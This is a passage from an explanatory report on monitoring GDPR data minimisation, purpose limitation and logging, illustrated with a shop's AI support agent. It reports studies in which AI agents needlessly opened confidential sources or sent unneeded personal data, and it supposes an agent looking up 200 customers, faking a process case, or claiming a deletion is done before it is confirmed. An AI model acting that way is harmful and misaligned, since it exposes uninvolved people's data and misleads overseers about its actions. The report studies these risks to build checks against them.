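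If minion follows a loop for only a fixed number of rounds, it may miss violations that need more. Otherwise, a programmer has to write down a condition that stays true in every round. The experiments also cover only short programs with precise rules. The shop could analyse its refund tool this way, because the tool is ordinary code. But a language model chooses which records the agent opens, and nobody can write the model's behaviour down as a short formula.

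### Enough data for everyone, or for each person

Requiring exactly the same output suits a yes-or-no decision better than a service that improves gradually with more data. If the shop recommends shoes based on past purchases, removing one old purchase may change the recommendations slightly without making them worse.

In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) distinguish two ways to define how little data is enough, both based on the quality of the results. A system can minimise globally, reducing the data as long as average quality across all users stays close to what it was, or per user, reducing each person's data only as long as that person's own results stay good.

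A shorter purchase history can be enough globally without being enough for every customer. Suppose the shop's recommendations score 80 out of 100 for each of 100 customers when it uses their full histories, and the shop accepts a loss of one point. If it keeps only the last ten purchases, 90 customers still score 80 and ten drop to 70. The average is 79, so the shorter history is enough globally and the older purchases look unnecessary, but it isn't enough for the ten customers who each lost ten points.

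In tests on recommender systems, Biega and colleagues found that using less data might not reduce overall quality much, but that the loss might fall unevenly on different users. The GDPR doesn't specify whether to measure the overall loss or the loss to each user. Both measures require comparing runs with more data to runs with less, and somebody has to choose how much loss is acceptable. To find out how much of a customer's history it needs, the shop also first has to process more of it than it may turn out to need.

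### A list of permitted data

These comparisons are unnecessary while the system runs if someone decides in advance what data each purpose requires and lists it as permitted. The monitor then checks every call against the list. The idea is much older than AI agents. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, describes *Hippocratic databases* as a forerunner. These databases attach a purpose and consent to the data and check both at each access.

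*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) applies a list of this kind to agents' tool calls. Suppose a user asks what the weather will be like near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The agent sends the weather service the hospital's name and full address. The service needs only the city, and the hospital's name suggests the user has cancer. ToolMinimize sits between the agent and the tool, looks up the minimum the tool needs, and changes the location to "New York, NY".

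It measures the improvement with a score. Each item of personal data that isn't on the tool's list adds its sensitivity (1 to 4) multiplied by a factor (0.2 to 1) for how far the user can trust the recipient. In the weather example, the hospital's name has a sensitivity of 4, and the street address and postcode 3 each. An outside service with no data protection contract has a factor of 1, so the call scores 10 before the change and 0 after it.

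On 307 real tool calls, ToolMinimize reduced this score by 81% to 92%, and every changed call was still valid for its tool. It typically added less than two milliseconds. So a monitor can check and correct excess data one call at a time, if somebody has written the list. The score can't show whether the list is right, because any item on the list counts as zero, however sensitive.

ToolMinimize also has to recognise personal data before it can compare them with the list. Its standard classifier found between 43% and 70% of the items, depending on the category. A hospital's name is harder to recognise than a phone number because it is sensitive only for what it implies.

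More broadly, a list covers a whole purpose, but necessity depends on the task. The shop's policy allows the agent to use an email address and an order number for support. If a customer asks only whether the shop delivers to Norway, the agent needs neither, but the check would still let it look up the customer's record. Removing the order number from the list would prevent that lookup, but the agent could then no longer process any refunds.

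Vague purposes make this worse. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that companies tend to define purposes as broadly as "improving services", and says agents could make it possible to minimise data for the particular task a user has authorised. It describes a design called AirGapAgent, which uses a filter to give the agent only the data the task requires. The filter plays the same role as Antignac and colleagues' minimiser, but without their proof that the result stays the same. *Privacy Preference Controls* lists as an unsolved problem how to work out what data a request in ordinary language requires.

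### Two hundred customers

Suppose a customer gives the agent an email address and an order number and asks for a refund. One lookup would be enough, but the agent instead works through the shop's list of recent orders, looking up 200 customers until it reaches the right one.

Every call carries only an email address and an order number, for the declared purpose of support. The check passes all 200, just as it passed the forty lookups of one customer's old orders. Yet 199 of the calls were unnecessary and exposed the data of people who had nothing to do with the refund. Recognising this requires knowing that the agent already had the order number and could have looked up the right record directly.

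So far, the shop's list restricts only the kinds of data the agent can use. *Agents That Know Too Much* points out that access rules can also cover rows in a database, so the shop could let the agent open only the record of the customer in the current chat. If each call includes that customer's identity, even a memoryless check can block the other 199 lookups. But the same rule would stop the agent from contacting 200 buyers about a dangerous fault in their shoes, so the shop would have to declare product recalls as a separate purpose with its own rows.

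A limit of three customers per request is more flexible but less accurate. It allows two needless lookups and may stop the agent before it reaches the right record.

A query can also cover too long a period. *PrivacyPeek* (2026), a benchmark of 1,182 cases that examines what agents acquire, includes cases in which an agent asks for records from a longer period than its task requires. The kind of data may be on the list and the purpose declared, so the list would also need a date range to catch such requests.

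Each of these additions settles the question about other possible runs in advance, for one kind of task. They work well for refunds, which are much alike, but less well for a general assistant, whose next task nobody has foreseen.

This explains an apparent disagreement about whether data minimisation can be checked call by call. Kahani and colleagues' C-Trace compares each call with a list, and they describe this check as data minimisation. Basin and colleagues built a tool that does something similar whenever a program reads personal data. In their example, an events website may use people's subscriptions to recommend events but not to display a profile. If the profile page tries to read the subscriptions, the tool returns a default value instead. They describe this as enforcing purpose limitation, but conclude that data minimisation "cannot be enforced by observing individual executions".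 Both positions are correct, because one call can show that data are outside the list but not that everything on the list was necessary.

### How often agents take more than they need

Researchers can measure excess collection more easily than a live monitor can, because they design the tasks and know what each one requires. Before building ToolMinimize, Li and Xu gave three models 20 everyday tasks and marked which personal details each tool needed. With an ordinary prompt, between 81% and 88% of the tool calls included at least one unneeded detail. When the prompt told the models to minimise personal data, the share fell to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only to 76% for Llama 3.3. All three models date from 2024, and 20 tasks is a small sample, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

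AgentDAM, a 2025 benchmark by Zharmagambetov and colleagues, tests agents that carry out tasks on websites. The agent receives some personal information along with the task, and the benchmark checks whether it discloses details that the task doesn't require. Li and Xu report that such agents were prone to using sensitive data unnecessarily. But AgentDAM measures what agents do with information they already have, so an agent could read far too much and still score well by not disclosing it.

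*PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) tests the earlier step, in which the agent decides where to look. In one of its 55 tasks, an agent booking a ride from an airport needs to know the arrival terminal. It can ask the user, check a public flight-tracking page, or open the user's private travel account, which also contains passport details. All three sources give the same terminal, so whenever an agent opens the private account, the researchers know it could have completed the task without it. An ordinary trace does not show this.

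Across five open-weight models, agents opened the confidential source in 30% of the runs in which they completed the task. When the user wasn't available to reply, the rate rose to 45%, even though the public source still had the answer. Telling the agent that the task was urgent made no detectable difference.

Biéchy and colleagues also tried two kinds of guidance. The table shows the average effect on how often agents opened the confidential source.

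| Guidance | Change from 30% |
|---|---|
| An instruction to prefer the least intrusive source that is sufficient | About 1 percentage point lower |
| A label on each source showing how intrusive it is | 7 points lower |
| Both together | 15 points lower |

Even with both, agents opened the confidential source needlessly in about one run in seven. A monitor with the same knowledge could do better. If the shop records that a public page always gives the terminal, a check at each step can refuse access to the travel account for that task. Outside an experiment, the public page may be out of date or missing, and the agent may learn this only by trying it. The monitor would then need memory to allow the private source after the public one had failed.

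## Purpose limitation: judging what an action is for

A list of permitted data for each purpose helps only if the monitor can determine which purpose a call serves. Suppose the shop's agent looks up Ana's latest order with her email address and order number. In one run it then refunds her shoes, and in another it adds her to a list of recent shoe buyers for a spring sale. The two lookups are identical, and the trace up to that point may not show which purpose each one serves.

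In the better consent formulas, the purpose was a field in the event, and somebody had to fill it in. *Privacy through Accountability* describes an audit algorithm for US privacy laws that automatically checks conditions about time but leaves conditions about purpose for somebody to check by other means.

Reading the program code doesn't reveal an action's purpose either. Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt, in *On Purpose and by Necessity*, imagine an online retailer whose staff can send any text to every customer. They could use the same function to warn of delivery delays during a strike, advertise a cat food dispenser or ask for votes in an election. The purpose has to come from a label on the software, an approved business process, or an analysis of which goal the action would help to achieve.

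### Labels on tools and methods

The simplest solution is to give each tool a purpose, as C-Trace does. Assigning purposes gets harder when one piece of software calls another. *Model-driven Privacy* (Krstić, Nguyen and Basin, 2024) distinguishes the declared purpose, which users read in the privacy policy, from the actual purpose, which is what the running program uses the data for. Developers label the program's methods (named blocks of code) with their actual purposes.

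The tool Basin and colleagues built on this idea keeps a stack of active purposes. When the program calls a labelled method, the tool adds that method's purpose to the stack, then removes it when the method finishes. The program can read personal data only if every purpose on the stack matches a purpose declared for those data, any condition attached to that declared purpose holds, and the person has consented to that purpose.

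Suppose the shop declares that it uses email addresses for support and marketing, and Ana has consented only to support. (The tool requires consent for every purpose, although the GDPR accepts other grounds.) A refund method calls a second method that suggests other shoes.

| Step | Active purposes | Ana's email address |
|---|---|---|
| The refund method starts and reads the address | Support | Available |
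| It calls the suggestion method, which reads the address | Support, marketing | Withheld |
| The suggestion method finishes, and the refund method reads the address again | Support | Available |

An unlabeled method, such as one that sorts a list, inherits the purposes of whatever called it. The tool therefore has to store purposes as it checks, but it discards each one as soon as the method finishes.

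Basin and colleagues tested the tool in a graduate course on security engineering. Sixty students implemented the privacy requirements of an event-management website twice, once by hand and once with the tool. With the tool, they needed 33% less time and wrote about an eighth as much code, and their applications were on average 64% less prone to privacy violations. Practice could explain part of the gain if they used the tool second. The students were also given the requirements, so the result is weak evidence of how well developers choose purposes themselves.

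A wrong label makes the check wrong. According to Krstić and colleagues, finding the purpose of code is difficult and can't readily be automated, so they suggest that developers or outside auditors review the labels. General tools are the hardest to label. The shop's notification tool is labeled as support, but the agent writes the text and could include marketing, as in "Your refund is on its way, and all sandals are 30% off." A tool that runs any database query could serve almost any purpose.

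Even with correct labels, the tool can miss later uses of data. Krstić and colleagues count only the first access to stored data as a use. If the refund method copies Ana's address into an ordinary variable and the suggestion method reads the copy, the tool doesn't check the second read. They rejected stricter definitions that cover copies and derived data because these would make usable applications much harder to build. The problem is worse with an AI agent, because after the tool takes "support" off the stack, the language model still has the address in its conversation and can use it in the next task.

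Fixed labels also leave out context. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, examine a system that gives each job role a purpose and lets people in that role use any data with the same purpose. They note that the system can enforce a purpose exactly only if some set of actions serves that purpose in every order and every situation. This is the condition φ = A* from the proof about memoryless checks.

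### Steps in an approved process

A business process is a set of steps that an organisation follows to reach a goal, such as treating a patient or delivering an order. If an organisation equates each purpose with a process, an action serves the purpose when it fits a step that the process allows at that point.

Petković, Prandi and Zannone (2011), in *Purpose Control*, use this idea to check whether people used data for the purpose they gave. In their example, Bob, a cardiologist, is also running a clinical trial. The hospital lets doctors read any patient's clinical record for treatment, but for a trial they may read only the records of patients who have agreed. Bob wants more candidates, so he opens records and gives treatment as the reason. One of the records belongs to Jane, who never agreed to research.

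A check of that request alone would allow it, because Bob is a doctor and says he is treating Jane. Petković and colleagues instead replay the log against the hospital's treatment process, which starts when a patient sees a general practitioner (GP). Each log entry belongs to a numbered case, and Jane appears in two cases.

| Case | What the log contains | Fits the treatment process? |
|---|---|---|
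| HT-1 | The GP examines Jane and refers her. Bob reads her record and orders a scan. A radiologist does the scan, Bob makes a diagnosis, and the GP prescribes treatment. | Yes |
| HT-11 | Bob reads her record. | No, because no GP visit or referral came first |

Bob reads the same part of the same record in both cases. The replay tells them apart as follows:

1. It starts each case at the beginning of the process.
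2. After each log entry, it works out every position the process could now be in. There may be several, because a cardiologist who has ordered a scan may or may not also have ordered laboratory tests.
3. If no position fits the entry, it reports a violation.
4. If the log stops partway through the process, it waits for more entries.

This check also has memory, storing the possible positions in each open case. It never reports an abandoned case as a violation unless the process has a maximum duration. Automation matters because, as Petković and colleagues mention, Geneva University Hospitals opened more than 20,000 records a day.

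Bob could try to disguise what he is doing by faking a whole case, but he would need help because other staff carry out the other steps. He could also attach his request to Jane's real case, but only while that case is at the right step. In the shop, a single agent carries out every step of a refund, so it could fake a whole case without help.

Logs also record smaller actions than process models do. "Examine the patient" is one step in a model, but it may involve opening several files. Petković and colleagues accept any action during an open step, which leaves room for unauthorised access. They therefore recommend also checking each request individually against the access policy.

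Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt apply the same idea to the GDPR. Their example is an online retailer with four processes: registering a customer, selling a product, mass marketing and targeted marketing. They record which data each process collects and uses, and can then generate a privacy policy automatically. Where software can't recognise the purpose, they add a step in which a person checks it. For example, a member of staff has to confirm that the text of a mass mailing is an advertisement before it goes out.

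Their model can also show when a purpose has ended. If a customer withdraws consent, the retailer can no longer start targeted marketing. No other process uses the customer's profile, so the retailer must delete it. But the model never gives a date for deleting the addresses of customers who stop buying, because they could always order again.

Process models misjudge lawful routes that nobody foresaw. If an ambulance takes Jane straight to the cardiology ward, Bob reads her record without a prior referral, as in case HT-11. The hospital can add an emergency route to the model, but only if somebody thinks of it. Tschantz and colleagues note that an earlier proposal, *Enforcing Purpose of Use via Workflows* by Jafari, Safavi-Naini and Sheppard, leaves the choice of permitted routes to the auditor's intuition.

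AI agents make this problem worse because companies use them partly to handle requests that don't follow a script. For example, a customer might want to return shoes that a friend ordered, and the agent would have to look up the friend's order first. A process with three fixed steps would block that lookup, but one that allowed any tool in any order would also allow the marketing list.

*A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) adds a useful test of whether the person can still achieve the purpose for which they accessed the data. With this test, the shop could refuse a refund lookup if its policy no longer allows a refund on that order. The test resembles strong compliance, which requires that at least one possible future satisfies all open duties.

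### Plans that serve a purpose

Tschantz and colleagues consider an action to be for a purpose if somebody chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose, even if the plan fails. They don't require a list of approved routes, so an unforeseen route can pass if it is a good way to reach the goal.

Their main example is a doctor who takes an X-ray at a hospital and sends the patient's record for further analysis to a private practice that the doctor owns. The rules allow the referral only for treatment, but an auditor suspects that the real purpose is profit.

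The auditor describes the situation as a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of planning under uncertainty. It has a set of states, the actions available in each one, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A reward r(s, a) measures how much action a in state s serves the purpose. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible is

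Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

where the sum covers every possible next state s′, and V(s′) is the highest value of Q available there.

In the example, the X-ray shows the problem clearly 90% of the time. Otherwise the doctor needs the private practice's test, which leads to a diagnosis 80% of the time. A diagnosis has a reward of 12, and nothing else has any. With γ set at 0.9, the doctor's choices after the X-ray have these values:

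| X-ray | Choice | Value for treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Diagnose at once | 12 |
| Clear | Send the record, then diagnose | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 |
| Unclear | Send the record, then diagnose if the test works | 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 |
| Unclear | Stop | 0 |

If the X-ray is clear, sending the record only delays the diagnosis, so no plan optimised for treatment includes it, but if the X-ray is unclear, sending the record is the best choice available. An auditor who sees only "record sent" can't tell whether the referral was for treatment, but one who also knows whether the X-ray was clear can sometimes prove that it wasn't.

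Their algorithm, AUDIT, makes three checks on a log:

1. The log is possible under the model, and the person always made the same choice in the same state.
2. No action has a lower value than the best one available at that point.
3. Every action except stopping has a value above zero. This catches pointless extras, such as sending the record after the diagnosis, when no reward is left to delay.

A log that fails any check can't have come from a plan optimised for the purpose. If the rule is "only for treatment", a failed check proves a violation, but a log that passes every check is inconclusive. For a rule like "not for profit", the auditor runs the checks with profit as the purpose, and a failed check proves that the doctor complied.

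Tschantz and colleagues designed AUDIT for use after the event, but it checks the log one action at a time. A monitor with the finished model could run the same checks live if it stored the current state and earlier choices. It would flag the agent that searched through 200 customers as soon as the agent made its first needless lookup, because going directly to the right order brings the refund sooner. In this account, purpose limitation and data minimisation partly overlap.

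An organisation can also run AUDIT on imaginary logs to write rules in advance. Tschantz and colleagues considered when a doctor may read the record of someone who might never become a patient, when the doctor could instead read medical literature and treat everyone better. If the chance of seeing that person is 1 in 10,000, the doctor may read the record only if it would improve that person's treatment about 9,700 times as much as studying would. A hospital could then tell doctors to read such records only when the person is much more likely than average to need care.

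These calculations quickly become slow as models grow. In the same experiments, one run of AUDIT took at most 27 seconds on models with 1,088 states, but up to 70 minutes on models with 16,250. The larger models differed only in having three patients instead of two and a doctor who remembered three earlier actions instead of two.

### How people understand "for a purpose"

Tschantz and colleagues compared their definition with one they attribute to earlier work, that an action is for a purpose only if it actually advances that purpose. They surveyed people online and kept 187 responses after excluding 20 from people who had misread basic facts. Each participant read four versions of a story in which a hospital case worker shares a patient's record with an outside specialist. Hospital policy allows this only for treatment. The table gives the share of participants who said the case worker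 had obeyed the policy.

| Case worker's plan | Treatment succeeded | Treatment failed |
|---|---|---|
| To treat the patient | 97% | 95% |
| To cut the hospital's costs | 24% | 17% |

The plan mattered far more than the result, but the stories described the plan explicitly, which may have led participants to focus on it. A monitor usually isn't told the plan and has to guess it.

That guess fails when the same behaviour fits two purposes. Suppose the X-ray is unclear and the doctor sends the record. This is the best plan for treatment, but if the doctor earns money from every referral, it is also the best plan for profit, and the log is the same either way. Tschantz and colleagues therefore consider it practically impossible to prove that somebody acted only for the permitted purpose. They think this matters little, since the doctor is at least doing the right thing. It matters more in the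 shop, where a lookup fully justified by a refund can also feed a marketing profile, so the monitor has to detect that later use.

People also pursue several goals at once. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), an earlier report by the same researchers, explains that one plan may contain actions for different purposes, and that it can be hard to tell which purpose each action serves. Their later paper, *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, extends the model to planners who can't observe everything, so that it can represent the information they have.

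AUDIT can also report a violation when the person or agent had no other purpose. A tired doctor who orders a needless test fails it, and so does an agent that opens the same order twice by mistake. Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that the model sets unrealistically high standards for people. The auditor also has to describe everything the person could have done instead, which is a lot of work even for one hospital department.

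### When data may serve a new purpose

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR allows personal data to be used for an undeclared purpose if that purpose is compatible with the original one. So even if the purpose of every action were known, a monitor couldn't apply the article just by checking each purpose against a list of declared ones.

The controller has to weigh the factors in Article 6(4) unless the new use rests on consent or a suitable law, or serves research, statistics or archiving in the public interest. The Swedish data protection authority (IMY) turns these factors into questions in *The GDPR fundamental principles*, including what kind of processing people can reasonably expect.

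Suppose the shop collected its support chats to solve customers' problems, and now has two other ideas for them.

| Factor | Tracing a faulty batch of shoes | Deciding who may buy on credit |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the original purpose | Close, because the chats are about problems with products | Weak |
| Context and expectations | Customers expect the shop to act on complaints | Customers don't expect a complaint to affect their credit |
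| Nature of the data | Some chats mention injuries | Some chats mention money trouble |
| Consequences | Safer shoes | Some customers can't buy on credit |
| Safeguards | The shop can remove the names first | The shop needs the names |

The first use is probably compatible and the second probably isn't. Training a new agent on the chats is harder to judge. It would improve support, so it is closely linked to the original purpose. But customers may not expect it, some chats mention injuries, and the new agent might repeat details to strangers.

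No fixed formula can replace this judgment. Article 6(4) gives the factors no weights, and it introduces them with "inter alia", so others may count too. Adding up the favourable answers wouldn't work, because one serious consequence can outweigh everything else. Safeguards can also change the outcome, so an incompatible use of a chat might become compatible once the shop has removed the names. And a trace doesn't show what customers expected when they wrote to the shop.

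The shop can, however, have a lawyer assess pairs of old and new purposes in advance and list the approved pairs. If each item of data is labelled with the purpose for which the shop collected it, a memoryless check can look up that purpose and the new one in the list. As long as every approved pair really is compatible, this check is a stricter substitute for the compatibility test, because it also forbids uses that nobody has assessed. Article 13(3) also requires the shop to tell people about the new purpose before it reuses data it collected from them, and checking that requires memory.

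### What authorities have said about AI agents

All of these methods need purposes specific enough to exclude something. A purpose as broad as "helping customers" would cover the refund and arguably the spring sale.

In January 2026 the UK's data protection authority, the ICO, published a report on its early thoughts about AI agents. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *ICO tech futures report* (2026), organisations should set specific purposes for each processing activity and not define them too broadly just because an agent can do many things. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes that the ICO explicitly says its report isn't guidance.

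Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, issued guidelines titled *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* explains that the AEPD supports clear rules on what an agent may remember, why and for how long. Keeping a lot of data "just in case" or to improve performance can conflict with purpose limitation. Using one agent for several activities risks "purpose drift", and separating those activities can reduce that risk.

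For the shop, that could mean separate memories for support and marketing. If Ana mentions a foot operation while returning her shoes, the agent would not have access to that conversation when it later writes her a marketing email. This would narrow the gap that the purpose stack leaves, because the address and the operation would no longer carry over in the model's conversation from one task to the next.

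The law firm Osborne Clarke also infers from the Spanish guidelines that an organisation will find it hard to justify its compliance with purpose limitation if it can't reconstruct where its data went. So besides logging the lookup of Ana's order, the shop needs to record whether her details then went to the refund tool or to the list for the spring sale.

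## Recording events the monitor can rely on

A monitor can check whether the shop's marketing emails followed consent only if something records every email, opt-in and withdrawal. If a nightly program copies customers' addresses to a mailing company without writing a log entry, the monitor will miss the violation, however good the formula is.

Gaps in the record can also cause false alarms. A lawful email looks unlawful if the opt-in wasn't logged, and a shop that erased the data on time appears to have broken the 30-day rule if the deletion wasn't logged.

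Programmers usually add logging code by hand, as Amir-Mohammadian, Chong and Skalka note in *Foundations for Auditing Assurance*. Even a formally correct audit can then go wrong, because it's unclear how the log relates to what the program did. Three research systems for web applications try to produce the necessary events more systematically.

### A manifest checked against the code

In *RuleKeeper*, Ferreira, Brito and colleagues (2023) ask developers to write a manifest, a structured file that lists an application's operations, the personal data it handles, its purposes and the lawful ground for each. The manifest also links each operation to a web address and each kind of data to a database column, so a program can recognise them.

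Their example is a website that sells bus tickets. Its manifest classes "subscribe to newsletter" as marketing, which may use only an email address. A developer then adds a feature that sends a promotional code to subscribers who have taken at least ten trips. To count the trips, the subscription code now reads the customer's tickets. RuleKeeper can find this mistake before release:

1. It analyses the code to find each web address the site responds to and the database queries that run there.
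2. It works out which columns each query reads or writes.
3. It compares these columns with the manifest and reports that the newsletter operation reads ticket data.

The developer then has to remove the query or change the manifest.

This analysis can miss things that the program decides only while it runs, such as a web address that a function generates, so RuleKeeper checks again at runtime. When a request arrives, it identifies the user and the operation, then intercepts the database queries and checks the purpose, the permitted data and the consent of the people the data belong to. It checks writes before the database carries them out, but reads afterwards, because only the result shows exactly which data the query returned.

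Ferreira and colleagues say the two checks together detect every violation within RuleKeeper's scope if the manifest is complete. Another of their examples suggests how a manifest can become incomplete. To prevent overbooking, a developer adds passengers' names to the timetable, which visitors can browse. The timetable contained no personal data when the developers wrote the manifest, so RuleKeeper would not protect the names until somebody declares the new column.

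The researchers tried RuleKeeper on four applications. For Habitica, a habit-tracking program with over a million downloads, they wrote a manifest of 168 statements and added ten lines of code. The manifest covered only 21 operations, and Habitica has more than 200 web routes, so covering the whole program would take more work. In the three applications that already existed, users waited 13.2% longer on average.

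### Labels that travel with the data

RuleKeeper checks data as they enter or leave the database. Fontus, a system for Java applications, instead attaches a label that stays with the data as they move through the program. Klein (2023), in *Exploring Synergies Between Privacy and Security Enhancing Technologies*, gives the example of an online shop whose purchase page stores email addresses for orders. A separate program later reads every address in the database and sends a newsletter to all of them.

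Fontus labels each address when it arrives from the purchase form. The label identifies the person and lists the permitted purposes, each with a company that may use the data and an expiry date. Before the newsletter goes out, Fontus compares its purpose with the label and can stop it. Labels like this usually get lost when a program saves data, so Fontus rewrites the database commands to store the label in an extra column:

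```
Before: UPDATE customers SET email = ? WHERE id = ?
After:  UPDATE customers SET email = ?, email_label = ? WHERE id = ?
```

Like the tags that Robol and colleagues recommend, the label lets even a memoryless check stop the newsletter, but it goes out of date when the customer withdraws consent.

Johns, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *General Data Protection Runtime*, applied Fontus to seven large open-source web applications without changing their code. Developers still have to list where personal data enter a program and where the program uses them. If they forget an export function, nothing checks the labels on the data that reach it. Klein reports an average slowdown of 27.8% over ten benchmark programs, ranging from a slight speed-up to a 111% slowdown.

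### Tracking each input to each output

A Fontus label holds a fixed set of facts, whereas the system in *Enforcing the GDPR* (Hublet, Basin and Krstić, 2023) attaches only an identification number to each input. An enforcer keeps the history, checks rules in MFOTL, and can block or trigger certain events. Applications run in WebTTC+, which passes these numbers on to everything the program computes from the input. When the application produces an output for some purpose, WebTTC+ reports a separate `use` event for every input that influenced it.

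Suppose Ana and Ben each enter their shoe size on the shop's website, and the shop wants to show the average in an advert. Only Ana agrees to marketing, and the shop claims no other legal ground.

| What happens | Events |
|---|---|
| Ana enters her size and agrees to marketing | `consent(Ana, marketing, 17)`, `collect(Ana, 17)` |
| Ben enters his size | `collect(Ben, 18)` |
| The program calculates the average | None, but the result now carries numbers 17 and 18 |
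| The program tries to show the average in an advert | `use(marketing, 17)`, `use(marketing, 18)` |

The enforcer finds no consent for input 18 and blocks the advert. A log of database queries would show that the program read both sizes, but not where they ended up.

WebTTC+ reports an erasure only after it has found and deleted (or reset) every database entry that contains the number. Such a report is better evidence of deletion than the "Complete" entries in the Dreyer Foundation's log.

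Data that never influence an output produce no `use` event, although the GDPR also counts storing and consulting data as processing. Hublet and colleagues argue that such data can hardly be necessary, so any violation involving them also violates data minimisation, which they consider impossible to enforce at runtime. It is reasonable to leave data minimisation to other checks, but if a shop collected every customer's date of birth and never used it, the monitor would raise no alarm.

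Three applications were built in WebTTC+: a microblogging site, a conference management system and a health record manager. Response time stayed below 75 milliseconds for tasks that handled a fixed number of items. WebTTC+ spent 70% to 90% of its running time waiting for the enforcer's verdicts.

This kind of tracking is much less precise for an AI agent. A language model's reply may depend on anything in its conversation, so a cautious tracker would have to attach every number in the conversation to every reply. One customer's withdrawal could then block unrelated replies. The shop can record events more precisely by having a program outside the model log each tool call and its result, although personal data in free text are harder to identify. The program should log a deletion when the database confirms it, not when the agent tells the customer it's done.

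### Three frameworks and 16 requirements

Kalinowski, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Making Web Applications GDPR Compliant*, compared the three systems. They worked with a specialist in data protection law to select 16 GDPR requirements by three criteria. Software had to be able to meet the requirement through verifiable technical measures, somebody had to be able to assess it from the software's behaviour, documentation or interfaces, and it could not depend on subjective legal interpretation or on the organisation.

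For each requirement, they examined whether the framework's developers claimed to support it, whether the code implemented it, and whether the framework enforced it in a small blog application. In the table, "supported" means the framework makes some provision for the requirement but does not fully implement or enforce it.

| Requirement | RuleKeeper | Fontus | WebTTC+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | Enforced | Enforced | No |
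| Data minimisation | Enforced | No | No |
| Storage limitation | No | Supported | No |
| Integrity and confidentiality | Confidentiality only | No | No |
| Lawful ground for processing | Enforced | Enforced | Enforced |
| Handling of consent | Supported | Supported | Enforced |
| Special categories of data | No | Supported | Supported |
| Transparency | No | No | Enforced |
| Information for the person (12 items) | 1 item | 2 items | 1 item |
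| Access | No | Supported | Supported |
| Rectification | No | Supported | Enforced |
| Erasure | No | Supported | Supported |
| Restriction | No | Supported | Supported |
| Data portability | No | Supported | Enforced |
| Objection | No | Supported | Supported |
| Records of processing (7 items) | None | 2 items | 1 item |

None of the three frameworks enforces more than five of the 16 requirements. All three enforce the requirement for a lawful ground, but a developer still has to choose the right one. Two of the researchers also helped build Fontus, one of the three, but there is little sign that they favoured it, since it enforces the fewest requirements.

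Some entries depend on how strictly one reads the requirement. WebTTC+ blocks uses for which the customer hasn't consented. But when a customer ticks "marketing" on an order form, the WebTTC+ browser extension by default records consent for every field, including the phone number. The `collect` event doesn't record why the shop collected each item, so the enforcer has no information showing that the phone number was only for delivery. Kalinowski and colleagues therefore conclude that WebTTC+ doesn't enforce purpose limitation, and its developers acknowledged limitations in this area.

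To check data minimisation, RuleKeeper compares each query with the maximum data the manifest allows. Kalinowski and colleagues point out that this maximum may exceed what the purpose requires, as can any list of permitted data. WebTTC+ deletes data when a user asks, but not when the user withdraws consent or the purpose has ended, although Article 17 covers those cases too.

The costs also differ widely. The response times below are for users who have all given consent.

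| Added cost | RuleKeeper | Fontus | WebTTC+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time with 100 simultaneous users | 131 ms (86%) | 137 ms (305%) | Crashed with several users |
| Response time with 500 simultaneous users | 1,104 ms (65%) | 3,543 ms (1,335%) | Crashed with several users |
| Storage for 500 registered users | 0.12 MB | 11.4 MB | 2.5 GB, mostly reserved in advance |

The frameworks use different programming languages and databases, so these figures don't isolate the overhead of each method. Kalinowski and colleagues had to contact the developers of all three to get the software running and concluded that none was ready for deployment.

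They consider RuleKeeper the least error-prone to set up because it blocks any operation that developers haven't declared. A forgotten operation stops working, which somebody will probably notice. With the other two, a forgotten label or check can let an unlawful use through unnoticed. But RuleKeeper's default doesn't help when developers forget a kind of data, such as the names in the bus timetable.

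### Auditing a log with gaps

Even a carefully designed log will lack some of the facts that a rule mentions. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, distinguish four kinds of gap:

- The rule may depend on a human judgment, such as whether a hospital believed that a death was suspicious.
- The event may not have happened yet.
- Another system may hold the relevant entry.
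- The log may be missing a moment in the past at which something relevant happened.

Their audit treats each basic statement in a rule as true, false or unknown. It fills in the known values and returns the part of the rule that is still undecided. When more information arrives, the next audit starts from that remainder.

One example rule requires an organisation's records department to answer a person's request for their own information as soon as feasible, and within 30 days at most. The first log has entries for days 1, 3 and 7, and on day 3 Alice asks for her medical record. The audit returns a specific duty to send Alice her record as soon as feasible, and by day 33 at the latest. It also keeps the general rule for any other requests.

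A later log adds day 11, when Bob sends Alice a message, M. The program can confirm from the log that Bob works in the records department, that the message went to Alice and that it met the deadline. For this reply, the audit leaves three statements for a person to check:

```
contains(M, Alice, medical_record)
AND NOT feasible(Alice, medical_record, day 3)
AND NOT feasible(Alice, medical_record, day 7)
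```

If all three are true, Bob's reply satisfies the duty to Alice, unless a fuller log shows that a reply was feasible at another moment before day 11. If M only acknowledges her request, the first statement is false, but another reply by day 33 could still satisfy the rule. If the log is known to be complete up to day 33 and contains no such reply, the verdict is "violated". If a second office may have answered Alice and its log is missing, the verdict is still undecided on day 60.

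In earlier examples, "undecided" meant that future events could change the verdict. Here it can also mean that the decisive event has already happened but isn't in the log. A monitor that treated every missing entry as proof that nothing happened would wrongly report a violation by an organisation whose second office had answered in time.

Garg and colleagues prove that the remainder gives the same verdict as the original rule on any fuller log. The proof assumes that new information only fills gaps and never corrects an earlier entry, so the method handles missing entries but not false ones. If the log records a failed deletion as complete, for example, the audit will accept that entry as true.

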